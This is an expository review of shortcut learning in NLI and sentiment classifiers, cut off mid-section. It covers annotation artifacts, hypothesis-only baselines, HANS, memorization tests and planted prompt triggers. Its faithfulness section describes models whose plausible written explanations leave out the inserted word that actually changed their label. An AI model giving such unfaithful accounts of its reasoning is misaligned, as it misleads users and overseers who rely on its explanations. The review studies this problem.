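# Spurious Shortcuts in Text Classification and Whether Chain-of-Thought Reveals Them

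## Text classifiers, shortcuts and written reasoning

Text classification assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Spam filters do this, as do systems that sort product reviews or flag abusive comments. Most current classifiers are language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict words. Engineers either train such a model further on labelled examples (fine-tuning) or describe the task to it in a prompt. They usually judge the result by accuracy, the share of test examples the model labels correctly.

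A text classifier can reach the right label by using a feature of the text that has nothing to do with the task, so we can't tell from accuracy alone how it chose the label. Recent models also write out reasons for their answers, which might reveal the irrelevant feature. But whether a model uses the feature and whether its written reasoning mentions it are separate questions.

### Two tasks

Most of the evidence comes from two tasks, sentiment classification and natural language inference (NLI). In sentiment classification, the simpler of the two, the task is to decide whether a review expresses a positive or negative opinion. In NLI, the task is to determine how one sentence, the premise, bears on another, the hypothesis. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives the three label definitions that crowd workers received: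 entailment if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, neutral if it might be true, and contradiction if it is definitely not true.

The best-known NLI dataset is the Stanford corpus, SNLI, with about 570,000 pairs. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) added explanations written by human annotators. One premise reads "An adult dressed in black holds a stick", and in the hypothesis an adult walks away empty-handed. The annotator explained the label, contradiction, by noting that holding a stick takes a hand. This is a task-appropriate justification because it connects the two sentences, as the task requires. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) state this requirement in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, where they write that interesting inference should depend on both premise and hypothesis.

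### Cues and shortcuts

A cue is any feature of the input that could push a model towards a label, such as a word, a sentence length or a style of writing. Many cues are good evidence. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) contrast "wonderful" with "Spielberg". Both words are associated with positive film reviews, but only the first expresses an opinion. They ask whether, all else being equal, one would expect the word to be a determining factor in the label. People find this easy to judge (two annotators agreed on 96% of words), but a classifier has only the correlations to learn from. In a simple word-counting model of film reviews, the name of the action star Steven Seagal carried more weight than the word "failure".

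A shortcut is a decision rule based on a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the classifier is meant to detect. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, illustrate the failure with a toy dataset in which "performances" appears only in praise. A model that learns to treat the word as praise will classify "lackluster performances" as positive.

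Researchers mostly use "shortcut" and "spurious correlation" informally, according to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024). The distinction matters because a spurious correlation can exist in a dataset without a model using it as a shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) separate the two terms in *UNMASK*. They define a cue a as spuriously correlated with a label y when P(y | a) differs from P(y) in the training data. This formula alone would also cover "wonderful" in sentiment classification, so someone still has to decide which cues are relevant to the task. A trained model may use only some of the cues that fit the definition.

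Their results show that a pattern in the training data does not settle whether a model relies on it. In MultiNLI, a more varied successor to SNLI, the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times higher when "never" is present. A stronger pattern, with "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, raises the odds tenfold, but neither of the two models they tested, BERT and RoBERTa, exploited it. A model relies on a cue if changing the cue while keeping the meaning changes the model's prediction.

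Gururangan and colleagues coined the term "annotation artifact" for a pattern that people accidentally introduce into a dataset when they write or label its examples. The workers who wrote SNLI's examples had to invent sentences that contradicted a given premise, and a quick way to do this is to negate something, so words such as "nobody", "no" and "never" became strong signs of contradiction. Such artifacts are common enough that a classifier without access to the premise labelled about 67% of SNLI correctly.

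Other cues are planted, meaning that experimenters deliberately tie them to a label in training data or in a prompt's examples. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) inserted the word "honestly" into restaurant and business reviews with a probability that rose with the rating, from 0% for one star to 100% for five, in steps of 25 percentage points. They then built a second test set with the probabilities reversed. Chew and colleagues instead planted cues by deletion, filtering Amazon reviews until every one containing "book" was positive and every one containing "movie" was negative. Experimenters know which cue they planted and how strong it is, but planted cues are less realistic. Zhou and colleagues argue that most are too crude to mislead a sophisticated model, and they add subtler ones, such as a formal or casual style.

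### Three kinds of written explanation

The oldest way to get reasons from a classifier is to ask for them after it has given its label, which produces a post-hoc explanation. Camburu and colleagues built a system that does this and also tried the reverse order, generating the explanation before the label. The reverse order became widespread as chain-of-thought (CoT), reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Early versions needed worked examples in the prompt. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) showed that the sentence "Let's think step by step" was enough, and this variant is called zero-shot CoT.

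The third kind comes from reasoning models, which developers have trained, largely by rewarding correct answers, to write a long trace before answering, even when the prompt doesn't ask for one. Like CoT, the trace comes before the answer, but it results from training rather than an instruction. The model may also add a short explanation for the user after its answer, so one prediction can come with two accounts of how the model reached it.

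Position matters because a language model produces text in sequence, each word depending on what stands before it. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on telecommunications networks, writes the order down explicitly. With x for the input, t for the reasoning and y for the label, reasoning first means

p(t, y | x) = p(t | x) × p(y | x, t).

The corresponding formula for a post-hoc explanation e is

p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) × p(e | x, y).

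In the second formula, the term for the label does not contain e, so nothing the model writes after the label can have influenced it. However, the request for an explanation is in the prompt, and Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that this request may affect the decision. In the first formula, the label depends on both t and x, so a cue in the input can affect the label directly rather than through the reasoning.

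Camburu and colleagues closed that direct route in their reverse-order system, where one network wrote the explanation and another predicted the label from the explanation alone. Accuracy fell from about 84% to just under 82%, while the share of correct explanations in a small hand-graded sample rose from 35% to 64%. Ordinary CoT doesn't separate these steps, so the model can still use the whole input when it answers.

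In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) examined how much five small models relied on their written reasoning in four yes-or-no tasks. They fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier, to each model's internal activations from just before the reasoning began, and used it to predict the final answer. The probes' AUC, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was above 0.98 for every model on spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour. It was between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction, where CoT tended to improve accuracy most. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most a fifth of the answers changed in 18 of the 20 pairings of model and task.

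So the answer was often more or less settled before the explanation began. But when Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with a version containing a deliberate mistake, every model changed more than half of its answers on the anachronism task, where the models needed reasoning least. Reasoning written before the label can therefore influence it, though the label would frequently have been the same without the reasoning. Cox and colleagues also use "post-hoc" for reasoning that comes before the label but after the answer is settled.

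### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what actually produced the prediction, and plausible to the extent that it convinces a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that the two must be kept separate and describe a hypothetical system that highlights the words supposedly behind each of its decisions. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decides. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality measures plausibility and should not be used to test faithfulness.

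Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a model can give a wrong answer and faithfully explain the bad reasoning behind it, and that a convincing explanation can leave out the factors that mattered. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, found a case of the second kind by inserting single words into NLI examples. In the premise, an older man was sweeping the ground while another person entered a building, and the hypothesis was that the man was outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct assigned 99.8% probability to neutral, but when "building" was changed to "greyish building", it assigned 93.8% to entailment. Its new explanation, that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, was plausible but didn't mention the inserted word that had changed its answer. In another example, inserting "exultantly" changed the label from neutral to contradiction, and the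 explanation did cite the word.

Siegel and colleagues also distinguish two senses of faithfulness that are easy to confuse because of the order in which the reasoning and answer are written. Written reasoning is causally faithful if the prediction depends on it, which is possible only when the reasoning comes before the answer. It has explanatory faithfulness if it correctly describes how the model made the decision, which a post-hoc explanation can also do. Whether a model mentions a cue it used is a question of explanatory faithfulness.

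Self-explanations can still be informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how well one model could predict another's behaviour with and without the second model's explanations. The explanations raised predictive accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. It reached the same conclusion about reasoning traces. But an explanation can be informative on average and still omit the one word that decided a particular case. Jacovi and Goldberg thought strict faithfulness was unattainable and asked for a graded measure. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of reasoning models, cites evidence that the degree of faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. Researchers cannot measure faithfulness directly, so they have to use proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models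 with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may disagree.

### An invented example

The following pair is invented, and later sections return to it.

Premise: "The hall was empty."
Hypothesis: "Nobody was in the hall."

The correct label is entailment, but the word "nobody" suggests contradiction because the people who wrote SNLI's hypotheses often used it in contradictions. To test whether a model relies on the word, one can replace the hypothesis with "The hall was unoccupied", which has the same meaning, and see whether its prediction changes. The model may or may not use the cue, and may or may not mention it in its written reasoning, so there are four possible outcomes.

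| Outcome | What the model might write | Label for "The hall was unoccupied" |
|---|---|---|
| Used and mentioned | "The hypothesis contains 'nobody', and negative words usually signal a conflict. Contradiction." | Entailment |
| Used, not mentioned | "The premise describes the state of the hall, while the hypothesis makes an incompatible claim about who was there. Contradiction." | Entailment |
| Mentioned, not used | "The hypothesis contains 'nobody', and negative words usually signal a conflict. Contradiction." | Contradiction |
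| Neither used nor mentioned | "An empty hall has no people in it, so the hypothesis must be true. Entailment." | Entailment |

The first and third rows contain the same text. In the third, the wrong label comes from a different fault, such as a bias towards contradiction when the hypothesis is short, and the remark about negative words misdiagnoses the error. Only the last column distinguishes the two rows. The text shows only whether the model mentions the cue, so testing whether the model uses it requires changing the input. A single rewording is weak evidence, because it changes the grammar along with the word and because models can answer differently from one run to the next.

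Here, an answer mentions, or verbalizes, a cue only if it cites the cue as a reason for the label. Repeating the cue from the input does not count. For example, a sound answer might say, "If the hall was empty, then nobody was in it," where "nobody" appears only because the hypothesis contains it.

If the premise were instead "The hall was full of dancers," the correct label would be contradiction. A model that compares the sentences would give that label, and so would a model that looks only for negative words such as "nobody." Both could add that dancers are people, which is true and the kind of reason the task calls for. Rewording the hypothesis to remove "nobody" may not distinguish the two models either, because a model that normally relies on that word can use the premise once the word is gone and reach the same label.

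The informative cases are bias-conflicting examples, in which the cue points to one label but another is correct. Wang and Culotta score their classifiers separately on such sentences, for instance negative reviews that contain "Spielberg". To find reliance on a cue, Ravuru and Srivastava first check whether a model predicts the cue's label unusually often when that label is wrong. Ordinary data may contain few of these examples, or none. In Poliak and colleagues' count of SNLI hypotheses, "Nobody" appears 52 times, always with the label contradiction, so researchers who want a case like the empty hall may have to write it themselves.

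## Annotation artifacts in natural language inference

The artifacts in SNLI and MultiNLI come from the way crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. Workers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels, and nothing stopped them from reusing the same few strategies. Gururangan and colleagues found that these strategies left traces in the wording and length of the hypotheses.

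### How the workers wrote

One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For entailment, the crowd worker wrote that there were at least three people on the dock, which is safely true because it leaves out who the people are and turns an exact number into a minimum. For neutral, the worker added a motive that the premise neither states nor rules out, writing that the woman was selling the sticks "to help provide for her family". For contradiction, the worker used "not", writing that the woman "is not taking money for any of her sticks".

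Other workers did much the same, and each label acquired its own vocabulary. Entailed hypotheses tend to replace specific words in the premise, such as "dog", "guitar" or "beach", with general ones, such as "animal", "instrument" or "outdoors". Neutral hypotheses add details that might be true ("tall", "sad", "favorite") or give a reason ("because"). Contradictions contain negations, "sleeping" and "cat", the last probably because so many of the photographs behind SNLI show dogs. Poliak and colleagues list ten words that signal contradiction, three of them about sleep, and suggest that describing a person as asleep is an easy way to contradict almost any activity.

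The instructions may have encouraged these habits. SNLI's guidelines used the example of two dogs running through a field. The sample answers were that there are animals outdoors, that some puppies are running to catch a stick, and that the pets are sitting on a couch. "Animal", "outdoors" and the added purpose all became artifacts, and Gururangan and colleagues think the example primed the workers.

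A hypothesis's length also helps predict its label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer, perhaps because workers often wrote a true sentence by deleting words from the premise. Every word also appears in the premise in 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, compared with 0.2% for the other two labels.

In SNLI, the word "nobody" is a reliable sign of contradiction, perhaps because the premises are photo captions, which mostly describe somebody doing something. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) reports 1,784 uses of "nobody is" in the training data, all labeled contradiction.

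### Guessing the label without the premise

Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier on hypotheses alone using fastText, a simple program that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and two-word phrases. Poliak and colleagues used a neural sentence encoder. Both groups compared their results with a majority baseline, which always guesses the most frequent label.

| Dataset | Majority baseline | fastText (Gururangan and colleagues) | Neural encoder (Poliak and colleagues) |
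|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI, same genres as the training data | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MultiNLI, new genres | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

The result has held up with newer models. Román Jaimes trained ELECTRA-Small, a compact pretrained model, and got 61.6% accuracy on SNLI from hypotheses alone, compared with 89.4% from premises and hypotheses together.

Poliak and colleagues tested their classifier on ten datasets, and it beat the majority baseline on six. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the only two datasets for which people were asked to write hypotheses. The classifier did no better than the baseline on three of the five datasets in which people only judged existing pairs.

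A high score without the premise is not always evidence of an artifact. On one dataset, built automatically from linguistic annotations, the hypothesis-only classifier reached 86.6%, above the best published result for models that use both sentences. Many hypotheses in that dataset state that someone or something was sentient, and knowing the words is enough to tell that experts are sentient and a campaign is not. Poliak and colleagues regard this as background knowledge about the world. On another dataset, the grammar of the hypothesis was a clue to the label. Software had created the hypotheses by swapping single words, and bad swaps tended to make them both false and ungrammatical.

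Gururangan and colleagues then tested models that do receive the premise. They called a test example easy if fastText had labelled it correctly from the hypothesis alone, and hard otherwise. The best of three leading models at the time scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI the scores were 87.6% and 64.1%. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap is consistent with that but doesn't prove it, because the hard examples could also be harder for other reasons.

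In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) built a more demanding hard set. They collected phrases that predict a label in the training data and kept the test examples in which every such phrase points to a wrong label. In one example, the premise describes a bare-chested man fitting his head and arm into a toilet seat, and the hypothesis says that "a gentleman with no chest hair" wrangles his way through it. The label is entailment, although "no" suggests contradiction and "his way" suggests neutral, each with a probability of about 82%. RoBERTa scored 75.8% on the hard set and 98.9% on examples where the phrases pointed to the right label.

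### Finding the telltale words

Gururangan and colleagues found their telltale words with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a word and a label equals the logarithm of p(label | word) / p(label), so a PMI of zero means the word carries no information about the label. Suppose a third of all hypotheses are contradictions. If a word occurs in 400 hypotheses and 220 of them (55%) are contradictions, its PMI with the contradiction label is log(0.55 / 0.333), or about 0.50 with natural logarithms.

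A word that occurs in only 20 hypotheses, 11 of them contradictions, has the same PMI, though 11 out of 20 could easily be luck. To deal with this, Gururangan and colleagues smoothed the raw counts by adding 100, an arbitrary choice. If the remaining hypotheses are split evenly between the other labels, smoothing reduces the PMI of the common word to 0.32 and that of the rare word to 0.04.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, replaced it with a standard significance test. With p̂ for the observed share of the label among the word's occurrences, p₀ for the expected share and n for the number of occurrences,

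z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀ (1 − p₀) / n ).

For the common word, the numerator is 0.55 − 0.333 = 0.217 and the denominator is √(0.333 × 0.667 / 400) = 0.0236, so z is about 9.2. For the rare word, z is about 2.1. Gardner and colleagues tested some 28,000 words at once, which would produce many false positives at an ordinary threshold, so they divided their 1% significance level by the number of words. This gives a threshold of roughly z = 5, which only the common word exceeds.

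At the same threshold, a word with 400 occurrences counts as an artifact if about 45% of them have the same label, while a word with 100,000 occurrences needs only about 34.1%. The test therefore catches very common words that are only slightly associated with a label, which a ranking by PMI misses. In SNLI, the two words with the highest z for neutral are "for" and "to", which often introduce a purpose. The word with the highest z for entailment is "there". These weak associations seem to affect models too. When Gardner and colleagues gave a trained model single words as input, high-z words made their associated label 8 to 15 percentage points more likely than low-z words did, though the researchers caution that one-word inputs are unnatural.

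Gardner and colleagues also explain why collecting more data doesn't help. Suppose there are two labels, A and B, and a word that says nothing about either, so that half of the sentences a writer might think of with that word fit A and half fit B. If the writer rejects a sentence that combines the word with B with probability r and thinks of another, all of the A half survives but only 1 − r of the B half. The share of A among the finished examples is then

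1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

When r is 0.5, two thirds of the examples containing the word have label A, no matter how many examples the writer produces. More data only makes the artifact easier to detect, because z grows with the square root of n.

Artifacts are also hard to remove by deleting examples, because deletion can create new ones. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses.

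Gardner and colleagues count every such association as spurious because they hold that no single word should carry information about the label in language understanding. By this standard, "wonderful" is as spurious in a film review as "Spielberg". They grant that it is sensible to use such words if the only aim is to classify reviews accurately. Their view is easier to accept for NLI, where a hypothesis should have no label without a premise.

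### HANS and the match between the sentences

Hypothesis-only classifiers cannot detect cues that depend on how the hypothesis matches the premise. If workers often made entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise, then high word overlap between the two sentences is a cue for entailment. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) describes three rules that a model could learn from this cue and introduces a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to detect models that use them. In each example in the table, the rule wrongly predicts entailment.

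| Rule | What it assumes the premise entails | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | Any complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

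The rules are nested. Every constituent is an unbroken run of words, and every such run consists of words from the premise.

The lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent rules all work well on MultiNLI. Its training set contains 2,158 examples that support the lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. The counts are 1,274 and 72 for the subsequence rule, and 1,004 and 58 for the constituent rule. About half of the 261 counterexamples to the overlap rule have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could handle them with a second shortcut about negation and keep the overlap rule.

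For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates, five in which the rule gives the right answer and five in which it doesn't, and generated 1,000 examples from each. They tested four models trained on MultiNLI. The strongest, BERT, had 84% accuracy on MultiNLI. On the HANS examples where the rules are right, it scored between 95% and 99%. On those where the rules are wrong, it scored 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents. Random guessing between the two labels (entailment or not) would give 50%. The other three models scored no higher than 11% on the examples where the rules are wrong.

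The sentences are harder than MultiNLI for people too, but crowd workers were about equally accurate on both kinds of example (75% and 77%), and linguists averaged 97%. So difficulty alone doesn't explain such one-sided errors.

McCoy and colleagues attributed BERT's errors mostly to its training data. BERT scored 0% when the subject and object were swapped, although other work had shown that it can tell the two apart. After they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training set, an increase of about 8%, its accuracy rounded to 100% throughout. When they left some sentence types out of the added data, BERT did well on some of the missing types but scored 0% on passives. The section on step-by-step prompting covers newer models' HANS scores, with and without chain-of-thought.

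### When language models write the hypotheses

Language models now do much of the writing crowd workers used to do, and they leave stronger artifacts. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave SNLI's original instructions to GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral 7B and had each write hypotheses for about a third of the premises. BERT, trained on the hypotheses alone, reached 96% accuracy on GPT-4's data, 91% on Llama-2's and 86% on Mistral's, compared with 72% on a matching portion of the human-written SNLI.

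The models' hypotheses resemble the workers'. All three models used general words for entailment and added feelings or intentions for neutral. For contradiction, they described an activity incompatible with the premise, as the workers did, but with far less variety. "Swimming in a pool" occurs in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions. The artifacts were similar enough that a classifier trained on the human hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's and 72% on other human ones.

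Some of the words that gave away the label came directly from the prompt, much as the example in the guidelines had primed the workers. For Mistral, "sitting" and "couch" indicated contradiction. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), which reports the same classifier results, notes that a capitalized "There" indicates entailment in the generated data but not in SNLI.

Some creators of newer datasets check for such artifacts. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) describes a Hebrew benchmark whose contradictions come from rules for editing true hypotheses. Its creators dropped six rules, including one that negates the verb, because a hypothesis-only classifier could spot the contradictions they produced. On four of the benchmark's five sources, such a classifier now does worse than the majority baseline.

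*SEA-NLI* (2026), a benchmark on Southeast Asian culture, reports that two versions of the language model Gemma scored between 21% and 29% when given only the hypothesis, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. This is weaker evidence than the Hebrew result, because a general-purpose model that hasn't trained on a dataset's hypotheses can't have learned the patterns peculiar to that dataset.

### Shortcuts or memorization

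Today's large language models (LLMs) usually answer NLI questions from a prompt, without being fine-tuned on SNLI or MultiNLI, so the old artifacts might affect them less. But these datasets have been online for years, and a model may have memorized parts of them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tried to separate the two possibilities by damaging the input.

The main test deletes every noun from both sentences. The bamboo-stick contradiction would become "A is not taking for any of her", which keeps the "not" but omits what the woman isn't taking. If a model still gives the right label, it may be using remaining words such as "not", or it may have memorized the example during training.

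They measured how much of a model's performance above chance survives the damage:

R = 100 × (damaged score − chance) / (undamaged score − chance)

RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, scored 87.8% on intact sentences and 72.8% on sentences without nouns. Chance is 33.3%, so the model kept about 72% of its above-chance accuracy without nouns (R = 39.5 / 54.5).

Raw accuracy can mislead here because damaged input often makes an LLM favor a single answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MultiNLI examples when their nouns were removed. Where a model provided a score for each possible answer, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtracted each answer's average score before choosing the highest. This correction raised DeepSeek's R on MultiNLI from 22% to 49%.

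They tested eight LLMs on MultiNLI and ANLI. ANLI's writers had to invent hypotheses that fooled strong models, which leaves less room for the usual cues. Every system that answers directly, including RoBERTa, kept 36% to 72% of its above-chance performance on MultiNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Model size made little difference. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, an open model trained on public data, kept 68% on MultiNLI and 14% on ANLI, while the 32-billion-parameter version kept 70% and 19%.

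The exception was Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering. It kept 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI, and with intact sentences it did better on ANLI than on MultiNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis urge caution because this is one model, tested on the first 400 examples of each task and scored on raw accuracy. The scoring may well matter, given how the correction affected DeepSeek's results. Mistral Large 3, the other LLM scored on raw accuracy, also had a fairly small gap (36% and 23%) even though it answered directly.

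#### Checks for memorization

The models showed no more familiarity with MultiNLI than with ANLI, though they should have if they had memorized MultiNLI. When asked to fill in a missing word that appeared nowhere else in the example, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded 29% of the time on MultiNLI and between 27% and 34% of the time on the three rounds of ANLI. For the larger OLMo 3, a measure of how predictable a text's rarest words are was highest on the first two rounds of ANLI. Qwen showed no similar pattern.

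Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also searched the public training data of OLMo 2, the previous version, for 13-word sequences from the benchmarks. They found 21% of MultiNLI's premises but more than 70% of the Wikipedia premises in ANLI's first two rounds. They rarely found long hypotheses from either dataset.

Having the premise in the training data did not consistently help on individual examples either. Of 80 comparisons between examples with and without such premises, only seven showed a reliable difference, where about four would be expected by chance, and the differences went in both directions. The search could detect only exact copies, and no one outside the companies can search the commercial models' training data, so memorization remains possible for those models.

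#### Examples that the hypothesis gives away

Evidence for shortcuts on MultiNLI itself is mixed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a simple hypothesis-only classifier, which labelled 54.3% of MultiNLI correctly, and used it to divide the examples into easy and hard, as Gururangan and colleagues had done. If cues that survive corruption of the input keep accuracy up, accuracy should fall less on the easy examples. The larger OLMo 3's accuracy fell 7.5 percentage points less on the easy examples than on the hard ones when nouns were removed, 10.2 points less when the words were shuffled and 18.1 points less when the premise was removed. The smaller OLMo 3 and Qwen3.8-27B showed the same pattern, though for Qwen the difference was only 2 points when nouns were removed.

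Keeping only nouns and verbs, a different kind of damage, reversed the pattern. The easy examples lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more than the hard ones in all three models. In the bamboo-stick contradiction, this damage removes the "not" and leaves "woman is taking money sticks". The reversal is hard to explain by general difficulty, since easy examples lost more points only when the damage removed the words that made them easy.

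The other five models did not follow the pattern consistently. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy examples than on hard ones when the nouns were removed, the opposite of the prediction. DeepSeek showed a reliable advantage for easy examples only when the premise was removed, and Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 showed none. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis do not settle on an explanation, but they mention two possible reasons: memorization and cues that their classifier cannot detect, such as the word overlap that HANS tests.

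#### The new examples

Their best evidence comes from 368 examples that no model could have seen. The premises are sentences from Wikipedia pages written after September 1, 2026. For most of them, two other LLMs wrote hypotheses in two styles. One style followed MultiNLI's instructions and examples, and the other avoided the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs without knowing the intended labels, and only pairs on which they agreed with the intended label were kept. This left 168 examples in MultiNLI's style and 148 written to avoid the cues, plus 52 pairs taken from successive versions of Wikipedia articles.

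The labels were even easier to predict from the MultiNLI-style hypotheses than from the originals. The classifier trained on MultiNLI labelled 65.5% of the MultiNLI-style hypotheses correctly, compared with 41.9% of the cue-free ones.

The table gives the share of above-chance performance, in percent, that each system kept without nouns.

| System | MultiNLI | ANLI | New, MultiNLI style | New, cue-free |
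|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 72 | 24 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 72 | 47 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 75 | 57 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 73 | 54 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 54 | 45 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 60 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 53 | 49 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | 52 | 37 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 43 | 38 | 50 | 42 |

All eight LLMs kept more on the MultiNLI-style examples, by 4 points for DeepSeek to 25 for Qwen, and memorization cannot explain this difference. When only nouns and verbs remained, all seven models tested this way kept less on the MultiNLI-style examples (42% to 59%) than on the cue-free ones (62% to 74%). When nouns were removed, MultiNLI-style examples whose label can be guessed from the hypothesis alone lost 11 to 28 points less than other MultiNLI-style examples. This difference was reliable for seven of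 the eight models, including Grok, whose reasoning did not prevent it.

The set is small, most examples had a single annotator, and none of the annotators was a native English speaker. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer than those with cues, though length alone would not obviously produce the reversal.

Models can be robust to damaged input without relying on shortcuts. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran a similar test on yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark. A classifier given only the questions couldn't beat the majority baseline, but five LLMs kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without the evidence passages, most likely because they had already learned the answers.

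Success on damaged sentences also does not show that a model uses the same cues when the sentences are intact. On intact sentences, the eight LLMs correctly labelled between 93% and 98% of the cue-free examples, so they can draw such inferences without the best-known cues.

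## How to show that a model relies on a cue

Damaging the input can show that a model does well without part of it, but not which cue the model used instead. To connect predictions to a particular cue, researchers have to control that cue. They can plant one of their own and see whether a model learns to rely on it, or edit a cue already in the data and see whether the prediction changes.

### Planting a cue in the prompt

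*Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2023) planted cues using in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from a few labelled examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning. The researchers gave models four labelled reviews and added a trigger to the end of every example with one label, say positive. The trigger was either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." The prompt then supported two rules, one based on the content of the reviews and one based on the trigger. To find out which rule a model followed, the researchers added the same trigger to test reviews with the other label. A model that follows the trigger will label these negative reviews positive.

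The table shows results on SST-2, a film-review dataset, for two sizes of GPT-2 and four sizes of OPT, a family of open models. The four OPT models range from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters.

| Model | Accuracy without triggers | Drop with word trigger (points) | Drop with sentence trigger (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 base | 50.2% | 0.2 | 4.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 63.3% | 51.1 | 48.1 |
| OPT 1.3B | 90.1% | 5.8 | 21.8 |
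| OPT 2.7B | 86.1% | 0.8 | 27.4 |
| OPT 6.7B | 93.5% | 8.5 | 23.6 |
| OPT 13B | 96.0% | 20.6 | 33.7 |

With the word trigger, GPT-2 large's accuracy was about 12%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. If the extra word had merely confused the model, its accuracy would have moved towards 50%, so the model was following the trigger.

Stray words could also lower accuracy by garbling the text. To rule this out, Tang and colleagues added triggers to only the prompt or only the test reviews. Triggers in the prompt alone changed accuracy by less than 5 points in all but one case, and triggers in the test reviews alone changed it by less than 4 points. Accuracy fell substantially only when both contained triggers. A trigger in just one of a prompt's eight examples lowered accuracy more than triggers in four of them.

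They concluded that larger models rely on such shortcuts more. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists several other studies with the same finding and suggests that this happens because larger models are better at learning any new rule from the examples in a prompt, including an unintended one. But the trend in this experiment is uneven. On product reviews, the sentence trigger lowered the largest OPT model's score by 34.6 points and the scores of the three smaller ones by between 49.2 and 58.6. GPT-2 base's score fell by 42.5 points there, but the same trigger lowered it by only 4.1 on SST-2. All six models are also very old, so the experiment's design is more useful than its numbers.

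### Planting a cue in the training data

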